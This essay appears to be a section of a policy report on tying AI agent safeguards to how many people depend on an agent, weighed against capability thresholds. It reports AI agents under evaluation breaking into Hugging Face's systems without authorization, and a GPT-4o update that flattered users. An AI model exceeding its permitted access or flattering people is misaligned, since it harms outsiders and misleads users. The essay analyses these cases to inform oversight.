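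The pipeline regulator, PHMSA (2026), had already allowed more than 45 operators to do this under special permits. It reports that no pipe covered by those permits failed in two decades, and it expects the new rule to save $461 million a year.

An agent's operator has similar choices. The operator can take away permissions, which is like lowering the pressure. For instance, the medical supply company's agent could be allowed to draft orders but not send them. The operator can also rebuild the agent to keep each customer's data and tasks separate, which is like installing stronger pipe, or leave the agent as it is and check its work far more often. Taking away permissions is quickest, so it can protect people while the operator works on the other options.

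### Water samples and population

US water suppliers must regularly test for coliform bacteria, which can be a sign of contamination. The number of samples depends on how many people the supplier serves. According to the schedule in the eCFR, the largest suppliers take 480 samples a month, while the smallest generally take one, though some can test less often.

| People served | Samples per month | People per sample |
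|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 300 | 3,333 |
| 4,000,000 | 480 | 8,333 |
| 8,000,000 | 480 | 16,667 |

The number of samples grows in proportion to the population up to about 100,000 people. It only triples between 100,000 and a million people, which is close to the square-root growth in the slower version of the effort formula, and it stops growing above roughly four million.

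The flattening makes statistical sense because the chance of finding a problem depends on the number of samples and hardly at all on the size of the population. If 1% of taps are contaminated and the supplier tests n taps at random, the chance of at least one positive sample is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 10% for 10 samples, 63% for 100, 95% for 300 and 99% for 480. These figures are only approximate because real suppliers follow a sampling plan instead of choosing taps at random.

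An operator who reviews 300 of an agent's tasks a month, chosen at random, has a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of an error that affects 1% of tasks, whether the agent serves 10,000 people or ten million. At five minutes per task, the review takes 25 hours a month.

Under eCFR's *Routine monitoring requirements for community water systems*, a state can also let a water supplier that uses only ground water and serves up to 1,000 people test every three months instead of monthly. To qualify, the supplier needs a certified operator, a clean record for at least 12 months, a satisfactory inspection and a further protection such as continuous disinfection. It can lose this lighter schedule within about a month, because it must return to monthly tests after a serious violation or in the month after it loses its certified operator.

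### A trigger for AI agents

A similar trigger for agents would start with a count of the people who depend on them. The medical supply company could update its list of dependents every month to cover everyone whose orders the agent handled in the past year. It should also watch for changes that the list would miss, such as when a program starts acting on the agent's output without a human check, or when the last employee who could do the job by hand leaves. Either change should prompt a review even if the count stays the same.

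The rule also needs thresholds. The effort formula adds about the same amount of work each time the number of people who depend on the agent grows tenfold, so thresholds of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on would be reasonable. A regulator could lower them for agents that can cause serious injuries.

The operator then needs time to comply, but the 24 months that pipeline operators get would be far too long. If the number of dependents doubles every three months, an agent that passes 10,000 will have 2.56 million two years later. A fast-growing operator therefore has to start early. If the safeguards take m months to build and the number of dependents doubles every d months, work should begin when the count reaches

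T / 2^(m/d)

where T is the threshold. With a threshold of 10,000, six months of work and a doubling time of three months, that is 2,500 dependents. An operator who starts too late can stop accepting customers or require a person to approve the agent's actions until the safeguards are ready.

With a single threshold of 10,000 people, an agent whose number of dependent users moves between 9,500 and 10,500 would enter and leave the stricter tier several times a year. Its operator might hire an outside reviewer in March and cancel the contract in May. The rule could move an agent up at 10,000 and back down only after it has stayed below 7,000 for a year. The gap between the two thresholds should be wider than the normal swings in the number of users. The EU's Digital Services Act has a waiting period but no lower threshold, so a platform keeps its special status until its user count has been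 below 45 million for a full year.

US water rules require some seasonal suppliers, such as a campground with its own well, to follow the testing schedule for larger systems in months when they serve more than 1,000 people, but the state can allow less testing in other months. Switching between schedules works because an extra water sample is cheap and needs little preparation, unlike an outside review or a backup system.

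A falling customer count can also be misleading. If half of the medical supply company's customers leave, the rest may be the ones who can't find another supplier of oxygen. The company should check what its remaining customers could do without the agent before it relaxes any safeguards.

Finally, each agent needs a named owner who is responsible for the count and the safeguards, and a deputy who has the passwords. The rule on certified water operators suggests that if the owner leaves and nobody takes over within a month, the agent should lose its power to act without approval. In the pharmacy, the agent would still have written its list of drugs, but a person would have had to approve each order.

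### Limiting dependence instead

An operator can also try to keep people from depending on a system so heavily. Google did this with Chubby, a service that lets programs on many machines agree on which of them is in charge of a task. Chubby failed so rarely that engineers on other teams built services that couldn't work without it. When it did fail, those services failed too, and many of the outages were visible to the public.

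Google's engineers responded by deliberately causing a Chubby outage in any quarter when real failures hadn't already brought its reliability down to the target. Teams that relied on it too much found out quickly, while the fix was still easy. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter on how the company sets such targets, explains that users rely on the performance they get, whatever the operator has promised.

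A service with a 99.99% availability target can be down for about 13 minutes per quarter. If real failures have used up three of those minutes, its engineers can switch it off for the other ten.

The outages made each team keep an alternative, which reduced how deeply people depended on Chubby's services but not how many people used them. The pharmacy could do the same by switching its agent off one morning per quarter and counting the stock by hand. The count would show whether the list was accurate, and the staff would remember how to do it.

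Planned outages suited Chubby partly because its direct users were engineers who could repair their own software. A patient on a ventilator can't do anything comparable. The hospital's staff could rehearse an outage of the booking agent on a copy of the calendar, or switch the agent off at a quiet hour with extra clerks on duty.

A blunter method is to cap the number of customers, for example at 10,000, which the operator could hold to until the next set of safeguards is ready. This is easy when the operator controls who signs up, but it doesn't limit how many of a customer's colleagues read the agent's output in a shared document.

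### The limits of testing before release

Testing gets much harder as the number of users grows, even if the agent doesn't change. If an agent fails on a share p of its tasks, the chance that it completes n independent test tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than p, the tester needs this chance to be at most 5%. For a small p, that means

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

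This is the rule behind the 3,000 patients that a device maker needs to show that a complication affects fewer than one in 1,000.

Suppose each user gives an agent 1,000 tasks a year, and the operator will accept one harmful failure a year across all users.

| Users | Tasks per year | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
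| 10,000 | 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

If a person needed two minutes to check each result, checking 30 million trials would take a million hours, or about 500 years of full-time work. A program could check some results automatically, such as whether an appointment is in the right slot. The 30 million figure is valid only if the test tasks resemble real ones and are independent. Thirty million variations on a few hundred invented emails would provide far less evidence. A single failure during the test would raise the number of trials needed to about 47 million.

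An operator could accept more failures as the number of users grows. If ten failures a year were tolerable with 10,000 users, three million trials without a failure would be enough, but that is still far too many to check by hand.

The same formula helps in judging PHMSA's record of no failures under its permits. If 45 operators had each run one such pipe for 20 years without a failure, those 900 years of operation would show only that the yearly failure rate per pipe is probably below one in 300. The real evidence is stronger if the permits cover many more pipes, but a record of no failures means little unless we know how many years of operation it covers.

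### Safeguards after release

An operator with 10,000 users therefore has to assume that some faults will survive testing, and limit the harm they do. One way is to release each update in stages. The 10,000 users in the example create about 27,400 tasks a day. If an update harms someone in one task in 1,000, and the operator takes three days to notice and withdraw it, it harms about 82 people. If the update goes to 100 users first, the first failure appears after about four days on average. An operator who stops the release within a day of that failure will usually have harmed only one or two people.

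Staged release doesn't help much with rare faults. If the update has a fault that harms someone in one task out of a million, the 100 users would take about ten years to run into it, so the update would almost certainly go out to everyone else.

Isolating groups of users from one another limits how many people such a fault can affect. The operator could divide the 10,000 users into 20 groups of 500, each with its own stored data and passwords, so that a planted instruction or a corrupted calendar reaches at most 500 people. If all the groups run the same model, they still share its faults, but the operator can reduce this problem by updating the groups on different days.

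Monitoring has to continue after the last group has the update. A monthly review of 300 tasks will catch common errors, but it would almost always miss one that affects a task in 100,000. The operator depends on complaints to find such rare errors, so the people affected must be able to report a mistake easily, including those who have never used the agent. The operator should also review a separate sample of orders from the 60 customers who need oxygen at home, because a random sample of 300 orders would include only one or two of theirs.

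Rolling back to the previous version is more complicated for an agent than for a chatbot, because restoring the old model doesn't reverse emails already sent or purchases already made. The operator also needs a record of every action since the update, a way to undo the reversible ones, and someone to contact the people affected by the rest.

Some failures start outside the agent. Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues (2017) write in *The Calculus of Service Availability* that "you're only as available as the sum of your dependencies". If the hospital's agent needs its model, a network connection and the records system, and each works 99.9% of the time, all three work at the same time only about 99.7% of the time. Patients would be without the agent for about 26 hours a year even if its own software never failed. The hospital needs a fallback for those hours, such as a printed copy of the next day's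 appointments.

An operator could add these safeguards roughly in the following order.

| Dependents | What to add | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A separate account, a log of actions and a confirmation before deleting anything | They take minutes and still help if the agent spreads |
| 10 | A named owner and deputy, and separate permissions for each user | The owner no longer gives every instruction or reads every result |
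| 1,000 | Staged updates, a monthly review of 300 tasks and a rehearsed fallback | The operator can't easily phone everyone after a mistake |
| 100,000 | Isolated groups, outside review, a backup that runs on a different model and a plan for closing down | One fault could overwhelm the people who have to repair the damage |

The numbers are only illustrative, and how heavily each person depends on the agent matters as much as how many people do. For example, an agent that controls ventilators should have a rehearsed fallback before it is used on its first patient.

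### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One OpenAI update shows how staged release can fail. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. It was sycophantic, meaning too agreeable. It endorsed people's doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before the release. The automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their suspicion, and it decided to trust the users' reaction.

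The trial with a small group was a staged release, but it produced the wrong result because it measured whether people liked the model, and a model that flatters its users will do well on that measure. A larger trial using the same measure would only have made OpenAI more confident in that result. The training had a similar weakness because OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this reward helped weaken the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

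OpenAI withdrew the model fairly quickly. It watched the model for two days, then changed its standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, which reduced much of the problem. It began restoring the old version the next day, which took about another 24 hours. Even with the old model at hand, the company needed about four days from the end of the release to the end of the rollback. An agent with the same fault could have sent a lot of angry emails for its users in that time.

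OpenAI wrote in its review that "with so many people depending on a single system for guidance", it had a responsibility to adjust. The same change in tone might have mattered little in a model with a hundred users. OpenAI concluded that no launch is really small, and it promised to let problems with a model's behavior block a release even when the measurements looked good, to give more weight to its expert testers and to add a test for sycophancy.

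### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah seems to have done the opposite, with doctors checking less of an AI's work as it treats more patients. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can exempt a company from particular rules for 12 months so that the company can try out an AI service. In 2026 the office did this for three companies whose AI handles prescriptions.

Doctronic's system renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs. A doctor must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a note by the law firm Dinsmore. The Utah Department of Commerce has summarized the conditions under which Legion's system renews psychiatric drugs. Nolla Health's system went further in October by issuing new prescriptions, for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

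| Company | A doctor checks each case beforehand | A doctor checks each case afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 in each drug class | During a second phase | Random sample of about 10% |
| Legion | First 250 | Next 1,000 | Monthly random sample |
| Nolla Health | First 100 | Up to the 500th | Weekly sample |

The companies must also meet conditions before moving to the next phase. Legion's system must agree with doctors in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), Doctronic must show consistent safety in each phase before the next begins, and the state can change or cancel the pilot.

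Evidence can justify this because a check is worth less when errors are rarer. Suppose a doctor's check costs $20. If one prescription in 100 contains a harmful error, the state's method of checking every prescription costs $2,000 per error caught. If the rate is one in 10,000, it costs $200,000, and the doctor might prevent more harm by seeing patients instead. At the start nobody knows the error rate, so it makes sense to check everything.

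The early checks don't narrow the possible rate of harmful errors by much. If doctors find none in 250 cases, the true rate is probably below 1.2%. If they find none in 1,250 cases, it is probably below 0.24%, which still allows up to 240 harmful errors a year if the system handles 100,000 prescriptions annually. Under Legion's conditions, four disagreements in the first 250 cases would be acceptable, though disagreements aren't always errors, because doctors also disagree with each other.

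The number of checks can still rise as the share of cases checked falls. A 10% sample of 100,000 renewals a year is 10,000 checks, compared with 250 at the start for one class of drugs. The pilots are therefore compatible with requiring more rigor as dependence grows, as long as the later samples are large enough and the state can quickly return to checking every case. The count should also restart when a company switches to a new model, because the earlier cases are evidence about the old one.

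Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical board signed a letter in April asking the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that nobody had consulted it and that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused because a doctor was still approving every renewal. It added that the AI must ask whether the drug still works and that patients must see a doctor regularly.

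The board's concern about slow harm is reasonable. A doctor who sees only the renewal request may approve it for the same reasons as the AI, so a high rate of agreement wouldn't show that a patient should have changed drugs a year ago. The state could check for this harm by taking a sample of patients whose renewals the AI handles and comparing their health after a year with that of similar patients whose doctors handle renewals.

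The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) preserves the right of Nolla's patients to seek legal remedies for physical harm under the laws it doesn't waive. The agreement also makes clear that the state isn't endorsing the company's AI.

### If the operator goes out of business

Careful engineering doesn't protect people who depend on an AI agent if its operator runs out of money. If a company that offers AI companions goes bankrupt and nobody takes over the service, every user loses their companion at once.

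If a buyer takes over, continuity can conflict with privacy, because the buyer may also get users' private chats. But without its record of past chats, a companion may no longer be the one a user cares about. Letting each user choose whether to transfer, download or delete their chats would respect both concerns.

Duties to prevent gaps in service would be more urgent for an agent that people need for medicine or money. The operator of the hospital's booking agent might have to give notice before it closes, keep the calendar in a format that another company's software can read, and set aside enough money to run the agent while the hospital finds a replacement. If the agent costs $10,000 a month to run and the hospital needs six months to replace it, the reserve should be $60,000. Someone else should hold the reserve, because creditors may be able to claim money in the operator's own account.

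The reserve should grow with the number of people who depend on the service. A larger service costs more to run, and its customers may take longer to leave if they all need help from the same few competitors at once.

### Who pays for a volunteer's agent

When other people build houses beside a gas pipeline, the pipeline's operator has to act. That is tolerable because the operator can recover the expense from its gas customers. A volunteer who gives an agent away has no customers to charge, and may respond to new duties by deleting the agent, as one Python programmer did with his package when the registry labeled it critical.

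It makes more sense to charge the organizations that rely on the agent, such as the 300 clinics in the earlier example that use a hobbyist's free agent. Suppose each clinic has 2,000 patients. With the costs and risks from the first example of the effort formula, even one month of safety work is worth paying for only if at least about 2,160 people depend on the agent, so no clinic would pay for it alone. Together, the clinics have 600,000 patients, which justifies about eight months of work. That would cost around $122,000, or just over $400 per clinic.

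Each clinic would still prefer to let the others pay. A health regulator could solve this by allowing clinics to use the agent only if they contribute to its upkeep or show they have done equivalent work themselves. A foundation or company could collect the money and hire engineers, and the volunteer could take a paid job there or hand over the project.

The volunteer might then only have to state plainly that nobody has tested the agent for medical use and give a few months' notice before removing it. Anyone who wants more should expect to pay the volunteer for it.

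## Whether breadth, capability or both should set the tier

The 300 clinics that share a hobbyist's agent have a reason to pay for safety work even if its model is weak, because so many patients depend on the agent. The leading AI laboratories instead add safeguards when a model becomes able to do something dangerous, often before anyone outside the company has used it.

### The case for capability

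The case for tiers based on capability rests on the premises that the worst harms require dangerous abilities, that a single user can cause those harms, and that a developer can test for the abilities before release, when nobody knows how many people will depend on the model.

A model with too little capability in biology to help anyone make a pathogen can't start a pandemic, however many users it has. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at models that could replace the few specialists able to develop new chemical or biological weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

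Limiting such a model to a single account wouldn't make it safe if the account belonged to a well-funded team.

The premise about timing is weaker than it looks. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but it can test a model's abilities only once the model exists, and the tests can miss some. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and techniques may bring out more.

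### Capability thresholds in practice

Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, which evaluates AI models, found that every policy it studied for the report's original 2024 version used capability thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes such policies as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

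OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main capability levels. When a model reaches "High", the company must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At "Critical", it must also have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend). Other company policies deal with other risks. If a model reaches none of the capability levels, Google considers its risk acceptable under the framework, however many people will use it. Google takes the scale of a release into account only later, when it judges how much risk of misuse remains after safeguards.

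Anthropic already considers both capability and usage. Its table of thresholds has a column headed "Capability or usage threshold", and one row covers AI systems that are "highly relied on", have extensive access to sensitive assets and have a moderate ability to act independently and deceive people. Anthropic expects this row to apply first to systems used inside AI companies, where they could influence the training of later models. Such systems may have few dependents, so the row concerns how heavily people rely on a system more than how many people do.

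SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers a developer as soon as it starts training a model that will use more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. A test based on the number of people who depend on an agent would give developers little advance notice, because no one depends on an agent before it launches.

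### Harm without dependents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents ran on an unreleased model, and no member of the public relied on them. If breadth alone had set their tier, they would have been subject to the lightest safety requirements.

It is clearer to count only people who rely on the agent's work as dependents and to deal with attacks on outsiders separately. Hugging Face could be called a dependent because the agents harmed it by acting wrongly, but that definition would also include everyone an agent might attack. A skilled hacking agent would then have billions of dependents, and the count would become an indirect measure of capability.

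OpenAI also based its response on capability. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. For models at least as capable as one called Sol, it now monitors all such training and all evaluations with tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running those models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models are approaching or reaching the critical thresholds.

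In September, Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Strict duties for such a model make sense even before it has any customers.

### The case for breadth

Capability thresholds don't cover ordinary mistakes by models that fall below them. The hospital agent that mixes up dates can delay a cancer scan without any dangerous capability, and the number of delayed scans grows with the number of patients.

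Röttger and colleagues make a similar argument about chatbots. A biased model can mislead people even if it is far from the frontier. They think wide use is almost certainly causing this harm already, but there is no consensus on how likely catastrophic misuse is. The harm from bias also comes from normal use, so safeguards against criminals wouldn't prevent it.

The people harmed by a shared failure often had no say in choosing the agent. For example, a hospital region that picks a cheap booking agent keeps the savings, while its patients suffer most of the harm from missed scans. The case for regulation therefore gets stronger as the people who depend on an agent come to outnumber its customers.

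Training compute is a poor guide to how many people depend on an agent, because two models trained with the same compute may have 500 users and 500 million. It is also becoming a poorer measure of capability. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the legal regimes it compares attaches duties to inference, the computing a model does when it answers or acts. An operator may make an agent more capable by giving it more time to work on each problem, without crossing any threshold.

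Small models are improving quickly too. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) compared more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to reach a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri also simulated disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns and found that nearly all could run on consumer hardware, assuming small models are good enough to carry them out. Lowering compute thresholds to catch these campaigns would disrupt legitimate work such as transcribing customer calls, which took more compute than the campaigns did.

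Puri's results count against compute thresholds, but they do little to support using breadth instead. A fraudster who runs a small model at home is a single user, and nobody else depends on the model. Testing what the model can do would be more useful than counting either operations or people.

### Four kinds of threshold

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for a working group convened by the state's governor, compares four kinds of threshold.

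| Basis | Example | When the figure is available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | At any time | Small companies can build very influential models |
| Cost | Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Ignores how widely people use the model |
| Model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | After training | It is unclear which tests to trust |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | After release | Developers may not know it, especially for open models |

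They recommend choosing a threshold that fits the rule's purpose. For example, a regulator could use capability test results to prevent misuse and a measure of impact to prevent large-scale disruption. They advise against relying on training compute alone, though it may work as an easy-to-apply first filter.

They also warn against letting companies decide for themselves whether a rule covers them, since experience with an earlier New York law on AI suggests many will conclude it doesn't. Someone other than the operator should therefore be able to check how many people depend on an agent.

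*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025), a set of comments on an earlier version, adds four criteria for a threshold: how closely it tracks the risk, how hard it is to evade, how clearly companies can tell whether they are covered, and how well it holds up over time. Arnold and Bernardo prefer combining compute with capability tests because they see practical problems with measures of impact.

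Breadth of dependence does fairly well on two of these criteria. It tracks the harm from shared failures better than compute does, and it should stay meaningful for longer, because a count of a million patients will mean the same thing in ten years, while 10²⁶ operations will probably produce a much more capable model than they do now. It does worse on clarity and resistance to evasion, since two honest operators could count the same agent's dependents differently.

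### Whether reach can cause a catastrophe

Röttger and colleagues concede that "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes". This seems right for the harm they studied, where chatbots gradually shift people's opinions. But they left out models used in infrastructure, healthcare and finance, where an agent's mistake can take effect immediately.

Suppose an agent dispatches ambulances for ten million people and handles a million calls a year, or about 2,740 a day. If 2% of callers will die unless help arrives within the hour, an update that sends crews to the wrong addresses for a day could kill about 55 people.

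Under OpenAI's governance framework, severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The dispatch failure would exceed the first limit, and a fault that cost a million people just over $1,000 each would exceed the second. But the framework covers only cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. An ordinary dispatching error fits none of these categories, so a weak model could cause harm on this scale without reaching any of the framework's capability tiers.

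However, wide reach alone would not cause the 55 deaths in the dispatch failure. Callers must also have no other way to get help in time, and the error must go uncorrected all day. If the dispatchers notice within an hour and go back to phones and maps, two or three people die instead. The concession about reach alone is therefore still correct. For an agent in an essential service, a regulator should count the people a failure could seriously harm and ask how quickly someone could take over.

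Even this failure is small compared with a pandemic. A regulator limited to one kind of threshold would have good reason to choose capability, but it can use both.

### Objections to breadth

Stricter duties for popular agents need not penalize success, because the expense per person is small if duties grow as slowly as they do in the effort formula. With the figures from the formula's first example, an agent with 10,000 dependents needs $33,000 of safety work, or $3.30 per person. An agent with ten million needs about $183,000, or less than two cents per person. Without any work, each person would lose an average of $10 a year. Arnold and Bernardo suggest considering exemptions for high-volume, low-cost services that couldn't survive the expense, but a service that can't spend two cents per person to prevent nearly all of that loss is a poor candidate.

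Companies might also split their products to stay below a threshold. If strict duties start at 10,000 dependents, a company could avoid them by selling the same agent under twelve names to 9,000 customers each, or 108,000 in total. A regulator can add up the customers of all agents that share an operator, much as SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates. If the twelve products really have separate data, passwords and update schedules, fewer faults can reach all the customers at once, and the company should get some relief from the strict duties.

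Adding up every agent that shares a model is harder. A shop whose agent has 40 customers shouldn't land in the top tier just because it uses a popular model. The model's developer should take on the duties that come with the larger total, because it can fix the shared faults. Capability thresholds also have loopholes. For example, a developer can train a small model to imitate a large one, which may give the small model similar abilities for much less compute.

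A third complaint is that user numbers are known too late. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can't easily follow rules about training data if it learns only after release that they apply. This matters less for duties that an operator can add to a running agent, such as staged updates and a rehearsed fallback. Operators also usually have a sales forecast, which could set the tier at launch until real figures are available.

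Capability findings can come late too. OpenAI concluded only on August 7 that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Eleven days later, many of its training and evaluation jobs were still on hold until the company could move them to more secure systems.

Röttger and colleagues worry that a reach criterion could dilute attention to the gravest risks and strain a regulator that needs experts in both kinds of risk. Suppose an agency has 12 inspectors for the most capable models, and a new law adds 200 widely used agents that each require one day of work a month. Those agents would occupy ten inspectors full-time, leaving two for everything else. The agency would need more money or help from other regulators. Health and financial regulators already know the services in which many of these agents work, so they could supervise those agents while the 12 inspectors stay with the most capable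 models.

### Three ways to combine the inputs

A rule could assign each agent a capability tier and a breadth tier, then apply the stricter one. It could instead multiply measures of capability and breadth into a single score, or set separate duties for the risks from each. The results differ most for agents that are high on one measure and low on the other.

Suppose breadth and capability are each scored from 1 to 4, and breadth reaches 4 at 100,000 dependents. An email sorter runs on a weak model and serves one person. A hospital booking agent runs on the same model and serves 600,000 patients. A researcher's agent can break into well-protected systems, but nobody else relies on it. Another agent with the same hacking ability maintains the computers of 300 large hospitals, on which ten million patients depend.

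| Agent | Capability | Breadth | Stricter tier | Product score | Separate duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email sorter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Basic safeguards |
| Hospital booking | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Protection against shared failure |
| Researcher's agent | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | Protection against misuse and escape |
| Hospital maintenance | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | Both kinds, plus checks on the agent's access |

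If strict duties start at a score of 9, which an agent in tier 3 on both scales would get, the product score exempts the researcher's agent from them. That agent could be as dangerous as the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but its low breadth offsets its high capability. The score also exempts the booking agent, because its low capability offsets its high breadth.

Lowering the cutoff to 4 would cover both, but it would also cover any agent in tier 2 on both scales, such as a moderately capable one that a dozen pharmacists share. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) interprets the EU AI Act as making high capability necessary but not sufficient. That rule would also exclude the booking agent.

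The product score fails because the two kinds of harm add up instead of multiplying. The average harm per year is roughly

pNL + qH

where p is the chance that the agent fails its N dependents, L is the loss to each, q is the chance that the agent attacks outsiders or helps someone else do so, and H is the harm to those outsiders. For the researcher's agent, a 1% chance of losing $1,000 comes to $10 a year. If it also has a one-in-1,000 chance of doing $1 billion of damage to outsiders, that adds $1 million. Having only one dependent does nothing to reduce the second figure.

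The sum is never more than twice the larger of its two parts, so the stricter of two well-chosen tiers approximates the total danger well. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) uses a similar rule, assigning a system the highest tier indicated by its capability, its autonomy, the domain it works in, or its declared use and safety record. The model doesn't count dependents, but a regulator could add breadth as a fifth input.

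Multiplication makes some sense for misuse, because each new user might be a criminal. If one user in a million would attempt a serious attack each year, releasing a model to 50 million people would lead to about 50 attempts a year. This is a good reason to consider the scale of a release, as Google does. But having only one user isn't a reason to clear an agent, because that user may be a criminal, or the agent might attack outsiders without being told to.

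The main drawback of the stricter-tier rule is that it can require the wrong work. The researcher would have to rehearse a fallback for dependents who don't exist, and the hospital region would have to guard an old model against theft even if anyone could download it.

Separate duties for breadth and capability avoid this waste. Röttger and colleagues note that harms from wide use need different detection and prevention methods than harms from advanced capabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly suggests auditing any system that meets a threshold for general capability or for a specific risk.

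Some risks still need a requirement triggered by breadth and capability together. The maintenance agent has the skill to attack a hospital and the passwords to get in, and the hospitals may be unable to run their computers without it. Its operator should have to show that each hospital can cut off the agent's access and keep treating patients. The other two agents under strict requirements don't need that test. Anthropic's row on highly relied-on systems also combines reliance with capability, and it applies at only a moderate level of ability.

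Separate duties add complexity because a regulator has to define and measure each risk, and may overlook one, just as OpenAI's four categories omit the dispatching error. A sensible compromise is to base the amount of outside review an agent gets on the stricter tier, and let the reviewers decide which safeguards its risks require. The limit on each person's risk would still apply in every tier, so the ten ventilator patients would keep their protection.

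### Limits on access and autonomy

A regulator could limit who gets an agent instead of adding duties as it spreads. Toh and Jain propose narrowing access as capability rises. Anyone could use small educational models anonymously, researchers and businesses would register for stronger ones, and only vetted organizations could use the most capable.

Restricting access to vetted customers reduces the chance that a criminal gets a dangerous model, but it doesn't necessarily limit how many people depend on the model. For example, a vetted hospital group could be the only customer for an agent that ten million patients rely on.

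Other proposals limit what an agent may do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes five levels of allowed autonomy. At the lowest, an agent works only when a person calls on it. At the third, it carries out multi-step tasks, but people supervise it and can interrupt or reverse its actions. At the fifth, it acts on its own within authorized policies. A very capable model can therefore run at a low level of autonomy.

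*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) uses separate scales for what a system can do and how far it acts without people. It suggests ways to move a system down these scales, such as checkpoints and staging an agent's changes before they enter an official record.

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, go further and propose adjusting the model itself. Their method would use the model's internal activity to measure how rigid its preferences are, how independently it works and how persistently it pursues a goal, then raise or lower each. Regulators could cap these settings for all agents, with lower caps in sensitive industries, and insurers could charge more for agents with higher settings. The method still needs testing on real agents, so regulators can't rely on it yet.

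Human approval takes more time as more people depend on an agent. The owner of an email sorter can approve its actions in a minute a day. If the hospital region's 600,000 residents each have three appointments a year, its agent makes about 4,900 bookings a day, and checking them all at 20 seconds each would take 27 hours of clerks' time daily. The region might reasonably have clerks approve only cancellations and urgent scans, and rely on staged updates and monitoring for the rest.

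Permissions also protect people only if the agent can't get around them. OpenAI hadn't authorized its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. A more capable agent needs stronger isolation to enforce its permissions, even if nobody depends on it.
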